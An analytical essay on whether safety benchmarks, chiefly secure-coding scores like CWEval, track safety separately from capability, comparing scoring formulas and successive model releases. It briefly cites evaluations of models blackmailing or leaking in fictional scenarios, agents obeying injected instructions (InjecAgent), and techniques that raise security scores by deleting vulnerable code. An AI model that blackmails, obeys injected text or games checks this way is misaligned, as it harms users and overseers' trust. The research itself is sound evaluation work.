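Suppose one model is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but its Brier score is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. A second model is always 85% confident and is right 95% of the time. It is underconfident, with a calibration term of 0.01, but its refinement term is only 0.0475, so its Brier score is 0.0575. Lower scores are better, so the second model scores better despite its worse calibration, because it is right more often.

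Calibration is less clearly separate from capability on other data. On PIQA, a set of common-sense questions, RMS calibration error had a 47.9% correlation with accuracy for chat models, which is above the paper's threshold for a low correlation. Still, other evidence suggests that calibration can change separately from capability. Chat models had an RMS calibration error 11.5% higher on average than base models, so the training that makes models more useful in conversation seems to have made their confidence less reliable.

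Wang and colleagues found the same sensitivity to scoring in R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Its official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Across 20 models, F1 correlated with MMLU results at 0.76. *Specificity*, the share of harmless records that a model correctly leaves alone, correlated at only 0.16. F1 is also seriously flawed here because a program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.690, better than five of the 21 models with usable results, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

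Ren and colleagues prefer scores that remove the effect of capability by design, such as RMS calibration error, to careful use of the Brier score. The Brier score works well for comparing two calibration techniques on the same model, since accuracy then stays much the same. But they argue that norms of careful use rarely last. Early researchers on image corruption, for example, proposed metrics that controlled for capability, and later work gradually stopped using them.

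For this reason, adamk and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks come with a published capabilities correlation, and that their designers look for properties that capability does not already improve. They also say that developers should claim better safety only if they have made differential progress, and that researchers should measure the correlations again as training methods change. They limit this advice to benchmarks whose scores researchers try to raise, because tests for whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold serve another purpose.

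Ren and colleagues test no secure-coding benchmark in the paper's main text, so readers have to infer their verdict on secure coding. An appendix table on weaponization gives one hint. It lists the "Instruct" part of Meta's CyberSecEval 2, scored by "safe suggestion rate", which has a correlation with capability of −85.8% for chat models and −48.9% for base models. They don't describe the test, but it probably asks a model to write code and then scans that code for insecure patterns. If so, the more capable models of 2024 wrote flagged code more often. A weak model might also have scored well because it wrote too little working code to contain a flaw, and a score that counts only working code could give a very different correlation.

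### Objections to the argument

Put as a chain of reasoning, the critique runs roughly as follows:

1. If more capable models reliably do better on a safety benchmark, the benchmark mostly measures capability.
2. Developers will go on making models more capable, whether or not anyone works on safety.
3. The relationship between capability and the benchmark will hold for future models.
4. The score will therefore improve without safety research, and safety researchers should put their effort elsewhere.

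A correlation across models between capability and safety scores doesn't establish that capability causes the better safety scores. In the discussion under the LessWrong post, shash42 pointed out that more capable models tend to come out later, when developers have more safety research to draw on, so safety training might explain why they do better. shash42 also warned that a benchmark's creators could artificially lower its correlation with capability by choosing models with many safety interventions. In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations are not evidence of a causal or intrinsic connection, and suggested calculating them within groups of models trained in similar ways.

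Base models have not had the fine-tuning in which developers do most of their safety training, yet among them ETHICS still correlates with capability at 70.3% and QuALITY at 90.5%. Safety training therefore can't account for most of either correlation. The jailbreak results, however, support shash42's view. Ren and colleagues found that resistance to human-written jailbreaks correlates with capability at −79.2% among base models but only −31.4% among chat models. This is probably because more capable base models are better at carrying out harmful requests, and refusal training then offsets part of the difference. If so, the correlation among chat models is low partly because of what their developers did, and is not a fixed feature of jailbreaks.

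Differences between developers support the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues measured how well about 40 models from 12 organisations resist jailbreaks, and how often they blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios. Models with similar MMLU and GPQA scores differed in safety depending on the developer. Within single organisations, the correlation between capability and safety varied in sign and averaged near zero. This evidence is suggestive at best because each organisation contributed only a few models, but a correlation across the industry can evidently hide much variation in how developers train.

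Another objection is that a rank correlation ignores the size of the improvement. If ten models score 90.0, 90.1, 90.2 and so on up to 90.9 in exact order of capability, the correlation is 100%, but the most capable model scores less than one point above the least capable. Nobody could advertise that gain as a breakthrough, and a safety technique that raised the score to 97 would stand out. The paper accounts for this by treating a benchmark as open to safetywashing when it has both a high correlation and a high *slope*, meaning that the score rises steeply with capability. It gives TruthfulQA's slope as 38.2 among chat models and 30.8 among base models, and describes MACHIAVELLI's slope as low.

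The commenter nostalgebraist complained that the methods section never defines slope, and that it is an odd companion for a correlation. For an ordinary regression line,

$$
\text{slope} = r \times \frac{\text{spread of benchmark scores}}{\text{spread of capabilities scores}},
$$

where *r* is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation and spread means standard deviation. Someone who knows *r* therefore learns only about the spreads from the slope, and nostalgebraist would have reported the variance of the benchmark scores directly, or else the slope alone. In reply, adamk largely agreed, and explained that the authors had concentrated on correlations to have one standard measure for all benchmarks. The paper's headline percentages should be read with that in mind, since most of them come without a slope.

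The prediction about future models is the weakest step in the critique. According to shash42, the correlations reflect past AI progress more than the benchmarks themselves. If developers started removing hazardous knowledge from their strongest models, for example, the correlation for WMDP would turn positive. In response, adamk conceded the point outright and said that the authors do not claim the correlations will persist. According to a footnote to the post, TruthfulQA was less correlated with scale among weaker models, and it is reasonable to expect the same change for sycophancy.

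The broad pattern that Desai and colleagues describe has since held across a change of model generation, but individual correlations can change a lot when the set of models changes. Wang and colleagues first found a correlation of 0.85 between MMLU and specificity on R-Judge using nine models, but it fell to 0.16 with 20. Two of their safety scores had a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but 0.02 among 18. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in magnitude. A correlation from a handful of models is therefore a poor basis for deciding which safety problems capability gains alone will solve.

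A high correlation can also be the goal of safety research. *The Sweet Lesson*, a later forum essay, argues that solutions to AI safety should scale with compute, for example by letting a model reason for longer about whether a request is acceptable. If such a technique works, safety scores will rise with compute because of safety research. adamk and colleagues accept this, and describe the ideal as training methods that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. Their test can therefore help identify where further work is needed, but it can't determine whether something is a safety property.

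Even a lasting correlation doesn't mean that a problem is getting enough attention, because it shows the direction of a trend but not when, or whether, failures will become rare enough. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly on the share of binary outcomes, such as harmful or harmless, which ignores how severe the failures are. The paper proposes multiplying a model's failure rate by how often people make the request in real use. In one benchmark, for example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of requests for hateful content. Weighting the failures by how common each type of request is in real conversations gives about one self-harm failure and seven hateful-content failures per 100,000 queries, a much wider difference than the refusal rates suggest.

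The same arithmetic applies over time. If a new model fails half as often as the old one but people use it four times as much, the number of failures doubles, even though the benchmark score has improved. Ren and colleagues accept that greater capability doesn't necessarily reduce overall risk, since it also makes misuse more dangerous. They advise leaving correlated problems to capability researchers, and call this a "bitter lesson" for the field. That advice depends on those researchers improving the property far enough and soon enough, and a correlation coefficient doesn't indicate whether they will.

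## How the choice of security score changes the answer

To apply the correlation test to secure coding, a researcher needs a single score for how securely each model writes code. Researchers use several different scores, which can rank models in nearly opposite orders on the same data.

Let *f* be func@1, the share of all samples that work, and *v* the conditional vulnerability rate, the share of working samples that are insecure. If every task has the same number of samples, then

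$$
\text{joint score} = f(1-v), \qquad \text{conditional security} = 1-v, \qquad \text{gap} = fv .
$$

The joint score is also called func-sec@1. If *v* stays fixed, the joint score rises with *f*, so a model that becomes better at programming scores higher even if it handles security exactly as before. The score can rise even if the model handles security worse. For example, if *f* goes from 0.60 to 0.90 and *v* from 0.40 to 0.50, the joint score rises from 0.36 to 0.45.

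The gap also rises with *f* when *v* is fixed, but a larger gap is worse. Suppose a new version of a model changes *f*<sub>0</sub> to *f*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>0</sub> to *v*<sub>1</sub>. The gap shrinks only if

$$
f_1v_1 < f_0v_0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \frac{v_1}{v_0} < \frac{f_0}{f_1} .
$$

So *v* must shrink by a larger factor than *f* grows. For example, if the share of working code grows by a quarter, the conditional vulnerability rate must fall by more than a fifth.

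The three scores differ only in how they treat broken code. The joint score counts it as a failure, and conditional security leaves it out. One minus the gap counts it as a success, because a broken program is not a working program with a vulnerability. This gives a fixed order:

$$
f(1-v) \;\le\; 1-v \;\le\; 1-fv .
$$

When all the code works, *f* is 1 and the three scores are equal. The choice of score therefore matters most for weak models and hard tasks.

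### Five invented models

The table shows five invented models, with ranks in brackets. Rank 1 means the highest value for functional rate, joint score and conditional security, and the smallest value for the gap.

| Model | *f* | *v* | Joint score | Conditional security | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 (5) | 0.45 | 0.275 (5) | 0.55 (3) | 0.225 (1) |
| B | 0.60 (4) | 0.40 | 0.360 (3) | 0.60 (1) | 0.240 (2) |
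| C | 0.70 (3) | 0.50 | 0.350 (4) | 0.50 (5) | 0.350 (4) |
| D | 0.80 (2) | 0.42 | 0.464 (2) | 0.58 (2) | 0.336 (3) |
| E | 0.90 (1) | 0.46 | 0.486 (1) | 0.54 (4) | 0.414 (5) |

The squared rank differences from *f* add up to 2 for the joint score, 26 for conditional security and 38 for the gap, which gives Spearman correlations with *f* of +0.9, −0.3 and −0.9.

If *f* is used as a proxy for general capability, the joint score makes secure coding look like a by-product of capability. Conditional security makes it look like a separate property, because its correlation with *f* is below the 40% that Ren and colleagues treat as low. The gap makes more capable models look less safe.

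The correlations for the joint score and the gap are so strong because *f* is a factor in both and varies more than security does. The best model writes working code 1.8 times as often as the worst, while the highest conditional security rate is only 1.2 times the lowest. The Brier score similarly mixes accuracy into calibration. Among models with similar functional rates, the joint score would mostly reflect security.

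### Nine real models

*CWEval* (Peng, Cui et al., 2025), which introduced the benchmark, reports func@1 and func-sec@1 for nine models from 2024. The share of samples that work ranges from 53% for Llama 3.1 8B to 81% for GPT-4o. The paper gives no correlations, so we calculated them from its results. The functional rate has a rank correlation of +0.93 with the joint score, +0.83 with conditional security and +0.12 with the gap, with smaller gaps again ranked as safer.

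The joint score was almost bound to correlate with *f* because, as Peng and colleagues note, func-sec requires working code. The correlation between *f* and conditional security is more informative because the formula doesn't force it to be high. In this group, the models that wrote working code more often also secured a larger share of it, which suggests that secure coding was improving along with coding skill.

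This is still weak evidence. With nine models, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 0.96, and the true uncertainty is greater because the models come from only four families. The improvement was also small. Conditional security ranged from 50% to 62%, so even the best model left more than a third of its working code vulnerable.

The correlation for the gap depends heavily on one model. Llama 3.1 8B has the smallest gap, 26 percentage points, because it produces so little working code, even though half of that code is vulnerable. Without this model, the correlation rises from +0.12 to +0.60. Four of the other models have gaps between 30.6 and 30.9 points, so a tiny change in the results could reorder them.

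### From Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro

The same problem affects comparisons between versions of a model. Santos de Moura and colleagues followed seven model families through successive releases. They found that func@1 rose from 0.69 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.94 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, released two years later. The gap fell from about 0.31 to 0.28, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.486). Judged by the gap alone, Google might seem to have made little progress on security.

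Dividing the gap by func@1 gives a different result. The conditional vulnerability rate fell from about 45% to 30%, by our calculation from the published figures. The table illustrates this with 100 samples.

| Result | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Works and is secure | 38 | 66 |
| Works but is insecure | 31 | 28 |
| Does not work | 31 | 6 |

If the conditional rate had stayed at 45%, the gap would have grown to 0.42. The rate fell by a third, but a 27% fall was needed just to offset the growth in working code, so the gap narrowed only slightly. Santos de Moura and colleagues recognise this and describe the newer model as more capable and more secure, with a gap that barely changed.

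The significance test also leaves the change in the gap uncertain. The published estimate and p-value imply a 95% interval from a narrowing of about 10 points to a widening of about 5. The study reports no equivalent test for the overall conditional rate.

Models with similar gaps can also differ in security. GLM 4.7 Flash, a small model from Z.ai, has almost the same gap as the full-size GLM 4.7 because its func@1 and func-sec@1 are lower by similar amounts. Santos de Moura and colleagues conclude that it is weaker overall but not specifically less secure. By the conditional rate, however, it is less secure, because fewer of its programs work and about as many of those are vulnerable.

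### Broken code that counts as secure

Many studies scan everything a model writes and report the share with no detected flaw, whether or not the code works. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, tested four techniques for making models write more secure code and found that a technique can raise this kind of score by breaking the program. In one case, they asked DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite for a function that creates files containing random numbers. Its normal answer worked but was open to path traversal (CWE-22). With CodeGuard+, a technique that pushes the model towards secure wording as it writes, the answer was only the import lines and an empty function.

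The effect on overall scores can be large. PromSec, another of the four techniques, rewrites the prompt repeatedly until a scanner finds no more flaws. Dai and colleagues applied it to GPT-3.5 Turbo on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks. We calculated the last two rows of the table ourselves.

| Score | GPT-3.5 Turbo | With PromSec |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit finds no flaw, working or not | 75.4% | 84.7% |
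| Passes all functional tests | 50.8% | 31.7% |
| Passes, and three scanners find no flaw (joint score) | 32.2% | 24.5% |
| Conditional security | 63.4% | 77.3% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 18.6 | 7.2 |

PromSec improves every security score except the joint score, but it gives the user less code that is both working and secure. Dai and colleagues also read 63 cases in which PromSec had turned working but insecure code from DeepSeek-Coder into secure but broken code. In 92% of them, PromSec had simply removed the vulnerable part. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2026), the published version of the study, reports that many of the techniques cut the original model's performance by more than half.

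SafeCoder, which fine-tunes a model on secure and insecure examples, shows the same pattern. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) found that CodeQL rated 64.8% of its output secure, but only 3.0% was both secure and functional. Peng and colleagues found that SafeCoder halved CodeLlama 7B's func@1 on CWEval, from 31% to 15%, and its func-sec@1 from 14% to 7%. The gap between the two scores shrank from 17 points to 8, which would count as a large improvement if the gap were the only measure. SafeCoder's developers had tested function and security on separate benchmarks and found no loss of function. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to avoid security-sensitive code altogether, which a separate test of ordinary programming would miss.

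Newer techniques can still sacrifice working code for security. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that 29.2% of the working samples from four open-weight models failed CWEval's security test. Giving the models relevant security information, such as CWE entries, made their code more secure, but less of it worked, which largely cancelled the gain in the joint score.

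Security scores that ignore function make weak models look better because they count secure code that doesn't work. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports security-only scores of 62.6 for Llama 2 and 62.5 for Mistral before any attempt to improve the models. But 44.2% of Mistral's samples are both secure and functional, compared with 33.0% of Llama 2's.

Other safety benchmarks have this flaw. AgentHarm tests whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks, and Wang and colleagues point out that it counts an agent as safe if the agent tries to do harm and fails. The small Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models they compared, perhaps at least partly because it failed at harmful tasks it attempted.

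### Conditional rates and the tasks behind them

Conditional security leaves out broken code, but this makes models harder to compare. Each model is scored only on the programs it got working, and a stronger model's score includes harder tasks.

Suppose a benchmark takes 100 samples from each model on easy tasks and 100 on hard ones. Working code is insecure 20% of the time on the easy tasks and 60% of the time on the hard ones, whichever model wrote it. A weak model produces 80 working programs on the easy tasks and 20 on the hard ones, so 16 + 12 = 28 of its 100 working programs are insecure. A strong model produces 90 of each, so 18 + 54 = 72 of its 180 working programs are insecure. The conditional vulnerability rate is 28% for the weak model and 40% for the strong one, even though both have the same rate at each difficulty level. If working code were insecure less often on the hard tasks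 than on the easy ones, the strong model would have the lower rate.

One remedy is to calculate the rate separately for each task and weight the tasks equally, using only tasks that every model sometimes solves. In the example, both models then score 40%. The disadvantage is that this excludes any task the weakest model never solves, including the hardest ones.

Wang and colleagues faced a similar problem with InjecAgent, which tests whether an AI agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. The share of usable answers ranged from 38.7% to 100% across models. They compared all models on the same 300 items and calculated lower and upper limits on the attack success rate by counting every unusable answer first as safe and then as a successful attack.

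For secure coding, these limits are the joint score and one minus the gap. They bound the share of a model's programs that would be secure if somebody repaired all the broken ones and left the working ones unchanged. The range is 38% to 69% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 66% to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ranges barely overlap, so security very probably improved on these tasks. Selection could explain the whole improvement only if about nine in ten of the older model's broken programs would be secure once repaired, compared with 55% of its working ones, and none of the newer model's would be.

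A technique can also raise conditional security by breaking vulnerable programs, because the calculation then excludes those programs. This could explain some of PromSec's rise from 63.4% to 77.3%.

Some published rates that look conditional on the code working also count issues in code that failed. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports 2.11 "issues per passing task" for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.45 for OpenCoder-8B, a weaker model. The study used SonarQube to scan the code for all 4,442 tasks, including those the models failed, then divided the total number of issues by the number of tasks passed. So the figures don't show how many issues the working code contains. They also combine vulnerabilities with general quality problems.

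### Which score suits which question

A company that wants to buy a coding assistant and use its first answer should look at the joint score, which gives the chance that one request produces code that works and is secure. It makes no difference to the company whether a higher score comes from better programming or better security.

If the company's programmers keep requesting code until it passes functional tests, they keep only working code. The conditional vulnerability rate, ideally with each task weighted equally, is then the risk that a program they keep is vulnerable, and the functional rate mainly affects how many attempts they need. The gap is useful to the team that has to find the flaws later because it predicts how many vulnerable programs per hundred requests will pass the functional tests.

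To find out whether security has improved beyond programming skill, a safety researcher should report conditional security on a fixed set of tasks, alongside the functional rate. The joint score would count ordinary progress in programming as safety, and the gap can make a model look worse for writing more working code. Even the conditional rate doesn't show whether a model lacks security knowledge or fails to use it.

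### The missing correlation study

No published study appears to give a capabilities correlation for a secure-coding benchmark that also checks whether the code works. Ren and colleagues report the nearest figure, a correlation of −85.8% for part of CyberSecEval 2. That part probably counts broken code as secure if the scanner finds nothing. Desai and colleagues grouped their safety benchmarks under seven concepts, none of which is secure coding.

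However, they have published the scores of all 53 models in their study, and they suggest that designers of new benchmarks test some of the same models. Testing all 53 on CWEval, with 100 samples per task, would require generating about 630,000 programs. Santos de Moura and colleagues generated 380,800 and kept to a budget of US$600 for access to eight commercial models, so the cost seems manageable. Availability could be a bigger obstacle, because Google no longer offers Gemini 1.5 Pro.

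*A.S.E* (2025) is another possible starting point. It scores 26 models separately for code quality and security on tasks from whole software projects. It reports that 91.7% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code was "qualified" and that 43.8% of the qualified code was insecure. But A.S.E counts code as qualified if the patch integrates and passes static checks, which is a weaker standard than passing functional tests.

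The study should correlate each model's capabilities score with its joint score, its gap and its conditional security on shared tasks. The general benchmarks used by Desai and colleagues test reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation, so the study should also compare security with results on a separate coding benchmark. Otherwise secure coding could look distinct from capability only because programming skill differs from what those benchmarks measure. The researchers could resample whole model families when they estimate uncertainty, as Desai and colleagues did, to account for similarities within a family. They should also report how much security improves with capability.

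If conditional security rose steeply with capability and their correlation exceeded 67.5%, the average correlation between general capability benchmarks, that would be good evidence that secure coding behaves like a capability. A correlation near zero would suggest that secure coding is a separate property. A result in between would not settle the question, because even with 53 models, a measured correlation of 40% would have a 95% interval from about 15% to 60%.

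## Whether successive model releases write more secure code

Without a proper correlation study, the best evidence on whether security improves with capability comes from comparing successive releases of the same model families. Two studies have made this comparison on CWEval, and their measurements agree much more than their conclusions. Cannavale and colleagues concluded that models are getting smarter but not safer, while Santos de Moura and colleagues concluded that newer models write more secure code.

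### GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama

Cannavale and colleagues tested four successive releases each of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Meta's Llama. Each of the twelve models wrote ten programs for each of the 119 tasks, for a total of 14,280. GPT-5.2, the newest GPT model in the study, can reason at length before it answers. The researchers switched this off because extra reasoning could have hidden differences between the trained models themselves.

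Given ten attempts, most of the models could produce working code for 90% to 95% of the tasks. Fewer tasks had a solution that was also secure: 81.5% for GPT-5.2, 75% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and about 64% for Llama 4 Scout. The gaps between the two rates were 10, 17.7 and 25.2 percentage points, respectively.

To test whether the gap had changed, the researchers fitted a regression to each family. In simplified form, the gap on task *i* for release *r* is

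$$
\text{gap}_{ir} = \alpha + \beta_r + u_i + \varepsilon_{ir} .
$$

Here α is the average gap of the family's first release and *β<sub>r</sub>* is the change in that gap by release *r*, so a negative *β<sub>r</sub>* means that the gap has narrowed. The term *u<sub>i</sub>* is how much harder task *i* is to secure than the average task, whichever release attempts it, and *ε<sub>ir</sub>* is the residual. Including *u<sub>i</sub>* means that releases are compared within each task, so large differences between tasks don't hide a small change between releases.

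| First release | Second release | Third release | Newest release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o: −0.047 | GPT-4.1: −0.144 | GPT-5.2: −0.216 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7: −0.044 | Claude 4: −0.059 | Claude 4.5: −0.129 |
| Llama 3 | Llama 3.1: −0.021 | Llama 3.3: +0.037 | Llama 4 Scout: −0.019 |

All the GPT and Claude changes are statistically significant, and none of the Llama changes are. Cannavale and colleagues call the improvement in GPT and Claude marginal, at about −0.05, but that figure covers only the change from the first release to the second. By the newest release, the gap had narrowed by more than four times that amount for GPT and almost three times for Claude.

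Santos de Moura and colleagues report that GPT's gap at k = 1, the share of programs that work but are insecure, fell from 0.360 to 0.144 in this earlier study. The difference is exactly 0.216, so the coefficients in the table apparently describe single attempts, although the paper's main results are for k = 10. OpenAI cut the gap by 60%, which is hard to call marginal.

The paper also concludes that security is "not an intrinsic byproduct of model scaling", but its results can't establish this. Llama, the family that did not improve, had 70 billion parameters in each of its first three releases. For the fourth, the researchers used Llama 4 Scout because their hardware could not run the largest Llama 4 model and another version was unavailable. Since Llama stayed the same size for most of the study, its results can't show what happens when models grow. OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose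 the sizes of their models, and each new release differs in its training data and fine-tuning.

### Seven more families

Santos de Moura and colleagues followed seven model families through three releases each. Google and OpenAI sell access to their models, while Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax are *open-weight* families, whose models anyone can download and run. Of the 32 models in the study, 21 were flagships and 11 were compact models, which are smaller or cheaper versions.

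The regression was similar, but instead of estimating *u<sub>i</sub>*, it allowed for correlation between results on the same task. Since every release attempted the same tasks, each coefficient is the difference between two average gaps, and the regression is mainly needed to estimate the uncertainty of that difference. The table compares each family's newest flagship with its first. "n.s." marks changes not statistically significant at the 5% level.

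| Family | First and newest flagship | Change in gap, k = 1 | Change in gap, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.175 | −0.148 |
| DeepSeek | V3, V4 Pro | −0.094 | −0.160 |
| MiniMax | M2.1, M3 | −0.056 | −0.085 |
| Qwen | Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 | −0.050 | −0.033 (n.s.) |
| Z.ai | GLM 4.5, GLM 5.2 | −0.046 | −0.077 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, Kimi K2.7 Code | −0.037 | n.s. |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.027 (n.s.) | −0.107 |

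In every family, the newest flagship has a higher func-sec@1 than the first. Every family also narrowed its gap significantly for at least one value of k, but none closed it. Among the newest flagships, the gap at k = 1 ranges from 0.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The claim about significance is a little generous, because each family had two chances to show a significant change. After a strict (Bonferroni) correction for the 14 comparisons in the table, only OpenAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax would still show significant changes. Still, the gap at k = 1 narrowed in all seven families. If the gap were equally likely to narrow or widen in each family, it would narrow in all seven less than 1% of the time.

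A narrower gap is also stronger evidence of improved security than it looks, because the gap tends to widen as models write more working code. In CWEval's original results, which the study reuses, 81% of GPT-4o's samples worked and 30% worked but were insecure, so nearly 40% of its working code was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol produces working code more often and has a gap of 13 percentage points, so roughly 15% of its working code must be insecure. OpenAI's models improved much more at security than at programming. The insecure share of Gemini's working code also fell, although its gap barely changed.

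Progress was uneven between releases. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, the middle releases in their families, both had narrower gaps at k = 1 than their successors. For the middle releases from Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, the gap hardly changed at k = 1 but widened significantly at k = 50 (by 0.074 for Qwen, 0.042 for Z.ai and 0.036 for Moonshot). This suggests that those models did about as well as before on average but no longer produced any secure solution to some tasks, even in 50 attempts. The k = 50 gap narrowed again with the newest releases.

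### Compact models

Santos de Moura and colleagues compared 11 compact models with the flagships of the same generation, at both values of k. The gaps did not differ significantly in 13 of the 22 comparisons, and the compact model had the wider gap in eight of the other nine. If secure coding simply followed capability, the compact models should have been consistently worse at it.

DeepSeek V4 Flash produces working code almost as often as V4 Pro at k = 1, but its gap is 0.059 wider, so the two models differ in security despite similar programming skill. OpenAI's compact model, GPT-5.6 Luna, is less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 weaknesses that the study examined closely. Its gap is also 0.063 wider than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

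The exception is Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose gap at k = 1 is 0.048 narrower than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two have the same func-sec@1, so they produce secure working code equally often at the first attempt. Flash's gap is narrower because it writes less working code overall, and all of the difference is insecure code. By our calculation, about 26% of Flash's working code is vulnerable, compared with 30% of Pro's.

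Comparisons across companies show a stronger link between security and capability. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) tested thirteen current models on a set of code-quality benchmarks and found that security rises with capability. Its security benchmarks include CWEval. Some of the rise in CWEval's joint score is probably due to programming skill, as it was for the nine older models in CWEval's own results.

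### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

The two studies agree closely where they overlap. Both tested GPT-4o, though in different versions, and measured a gap of about 0.3 at k = 1. Both also found a large improvement in later GPT models. They disagree mostly about open-weight models, which Cannavale and colleagues describe as stagnating.

They based that description on Llama alone. In the later study, all five open-weight families narrowed their gaps significantly for at least one value of k, and DeepSeek did about as well as OpenAI at k = 50. The newest flagship from Google, a proprietary developer, has almost the same gap at k = 1 (0.28) as Llama 4 Scout (0.296). Whether a company publishes its models' weights evidently doesn't determine how secure their code is.

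Llama's results might also have looked better over a longer period. By the study's dates, its four releases span only nine months, ending in January 2025, while the GPT releases span 20 months. Llama's gap widened slightly at version 3.3 and then narrowed again, much as the gaps of Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot did at their middle releases. Santos de Moura and colleagues suggest that Llama could have been following a similar path despite its apparent stagnation.

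Whether a family's improvement is significant also depends on k, the number of attempts. Google's improvement is significant at k = 50 but not at k = 1, while Qwen's and Moonshot's are significant at k = 1 but not at k = 50. A study that reported only one value of k would have classified at least one of these families as stagnant. Cannavale and colleagues mainly reported k = 10.

Another difference is that most of the models in the later study reason before they answer, while Cannavale and colleagues turned reasoning off for GPT-5.2. Google's and OpenAI's gaps narrowed most between their first and second flagships in the study, by 0.065 and 0.205 at k = 1, when both companies introduced reasoning. Veracode (2025), which sells code-security tools, found a marked improvement only in OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models.

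But reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 achieved its 60% reduction without it. None of the DeepSeek models in the later study used reasoning either, yet DeepSeek's gap narrowed more than any other open-weight family's. DeepSeek V3.2 is the same size as V3, but its gap at k = 50 is 0.114 narrower, so the improvement did not require a larger model.

A fairer test runs the same model with and without reasoning. *Compared to What?* (2026) did this for code that sets up servers and networks, and found that built-in reasoning reduced the density of security problems by 13.2% on simple tasks. Prompting the model to think step by step had no significant effect. The models used a median of only 29 tokens for reasoning on these tasks, so longer reasoning may have a larger effect.

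The security of a model's code probably depends more on what the model reasons about than on how long it reasons. *SecPI* (2026) trained reasoning models to consider security without being asked. It also examined the reasoning of one model, QwQ 32B, on CWEval and another benchmark, and found that better reasoning about security was associated with more secure code.

### Persistent and disappearing weaknesses

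The averages combine weaknesses that have almost disappeared with others that no developer has fixed. Log injection (CWE-117) and HTTP response splitting (CWE-113) remain near the maximum conditional vulnerability rate in almost every model in both studies. For response splitting, Santos de Moura and colleagues found code that checks the type of the header value but doesn't remove line breaks before using it.

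The only real exception is OpenAI's models on response splitting. More than half of GPT-5's working programs were secure against it, but its successor lost part of that gain. Santos de Moura and colleagues take GPT-5's result as evidence that the problem is not a limit of capability, though one model's success is weak evidence of what the others can do. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) also found in its own tests that log injection remains a problem.

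Server-side request forgery (CWE-918), by contrast, has become less common. It lets an attacker supply an address and get the server to fetch something it should not, such as a page on the company's internal network. In the later study, the rate ended lower than it started in every model family, for both flagship and compact models. In the earlier study, the weakness appeared in 90% of GPT-4 Turbo's working code and in none from the other eleven models.

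On several other weaknesses, families diverged:

- Cross-site scripting (CWE-79): the newest OpenAI flagship has a rate of zero, and Google, DeepSeek and MiniMax have cut theirs sharply. Qwen remains at the maximum and Moonshot has become worse.
- Path traversal (CWE-22): OpenAI and DeepSeek improved strongly, but every other newest model still leaves at least half of its working code vulnerable. Claude Sonnet's rate fell from 0.99 to 0.44 in the earlier study.
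- XPath injection (CWE-643), where user input alters a query to an XML document: OpenAI has eliminated it and Moonshot and Z.ai nearly have, while most of the working code from Google's and DeepSeek's flagships is vulnerable. All four Claude Sonnet models failed every time.

Such different results make it unlikely that these weaknesses disappear once models reach some level of general capability. Gemini 3.1 Pro is far more capable than GPT-4 Turbo, yet it usually writes injectable XPath queries and GPT-4 Turbo did not. Training data or fine-tuning could explain the difference, but neither study could examine them.

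Across these releases, forged server requests became rarer as models became more capable, while log injection stayed as common as before, so the correlation test would classify the two weaknesses differently. A single secure-coding score averages them, and its correlation with capability depends partly on how many tasks the benchmark has for each.

### New weaknesses in newer models

Some weaknesses have become more common. Newer flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek all did worse than their predecessors on uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400), which lets an attacker make a program use so much time or memory that it stops serving other people. Santos de Moura and colleagues read the code and found the same cause in all three model families.

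The task involves searching a text for a pattern that the caller supplies. Earlier models treated the pattern as ordinary text. The newest ones treat it as a *regular expression*, a compact notation for describing text, in which `a+` means "one or more letters a". In Python, the difference looks roughly like this:

```python
# Earlier models: plain text search
def contains(pattern, text):
    return pattern in text

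# Newest flagships: regular expression
def contains(pattern, text):
    return re.search(pattern, text) is not None
```

For ordinary words, the two functions give the same answer, so both pass simple functional tests. But suppose an attacker sends the pattern `(a+)+$` and a text of forty a's followed by an exclamation mark. The pattern matches one or more groups of a's that reach the end of the text. The exclamation mark makes a match impossible, but Python's search tries every way to divide the a's into groups before it fails. A run of *n* letters can be divided in 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> ways, which is about 550 billion for forty letters, so the program hangs. The plain search looks for the literal characters `(a+)+$`, doesn't find them and returns at once.

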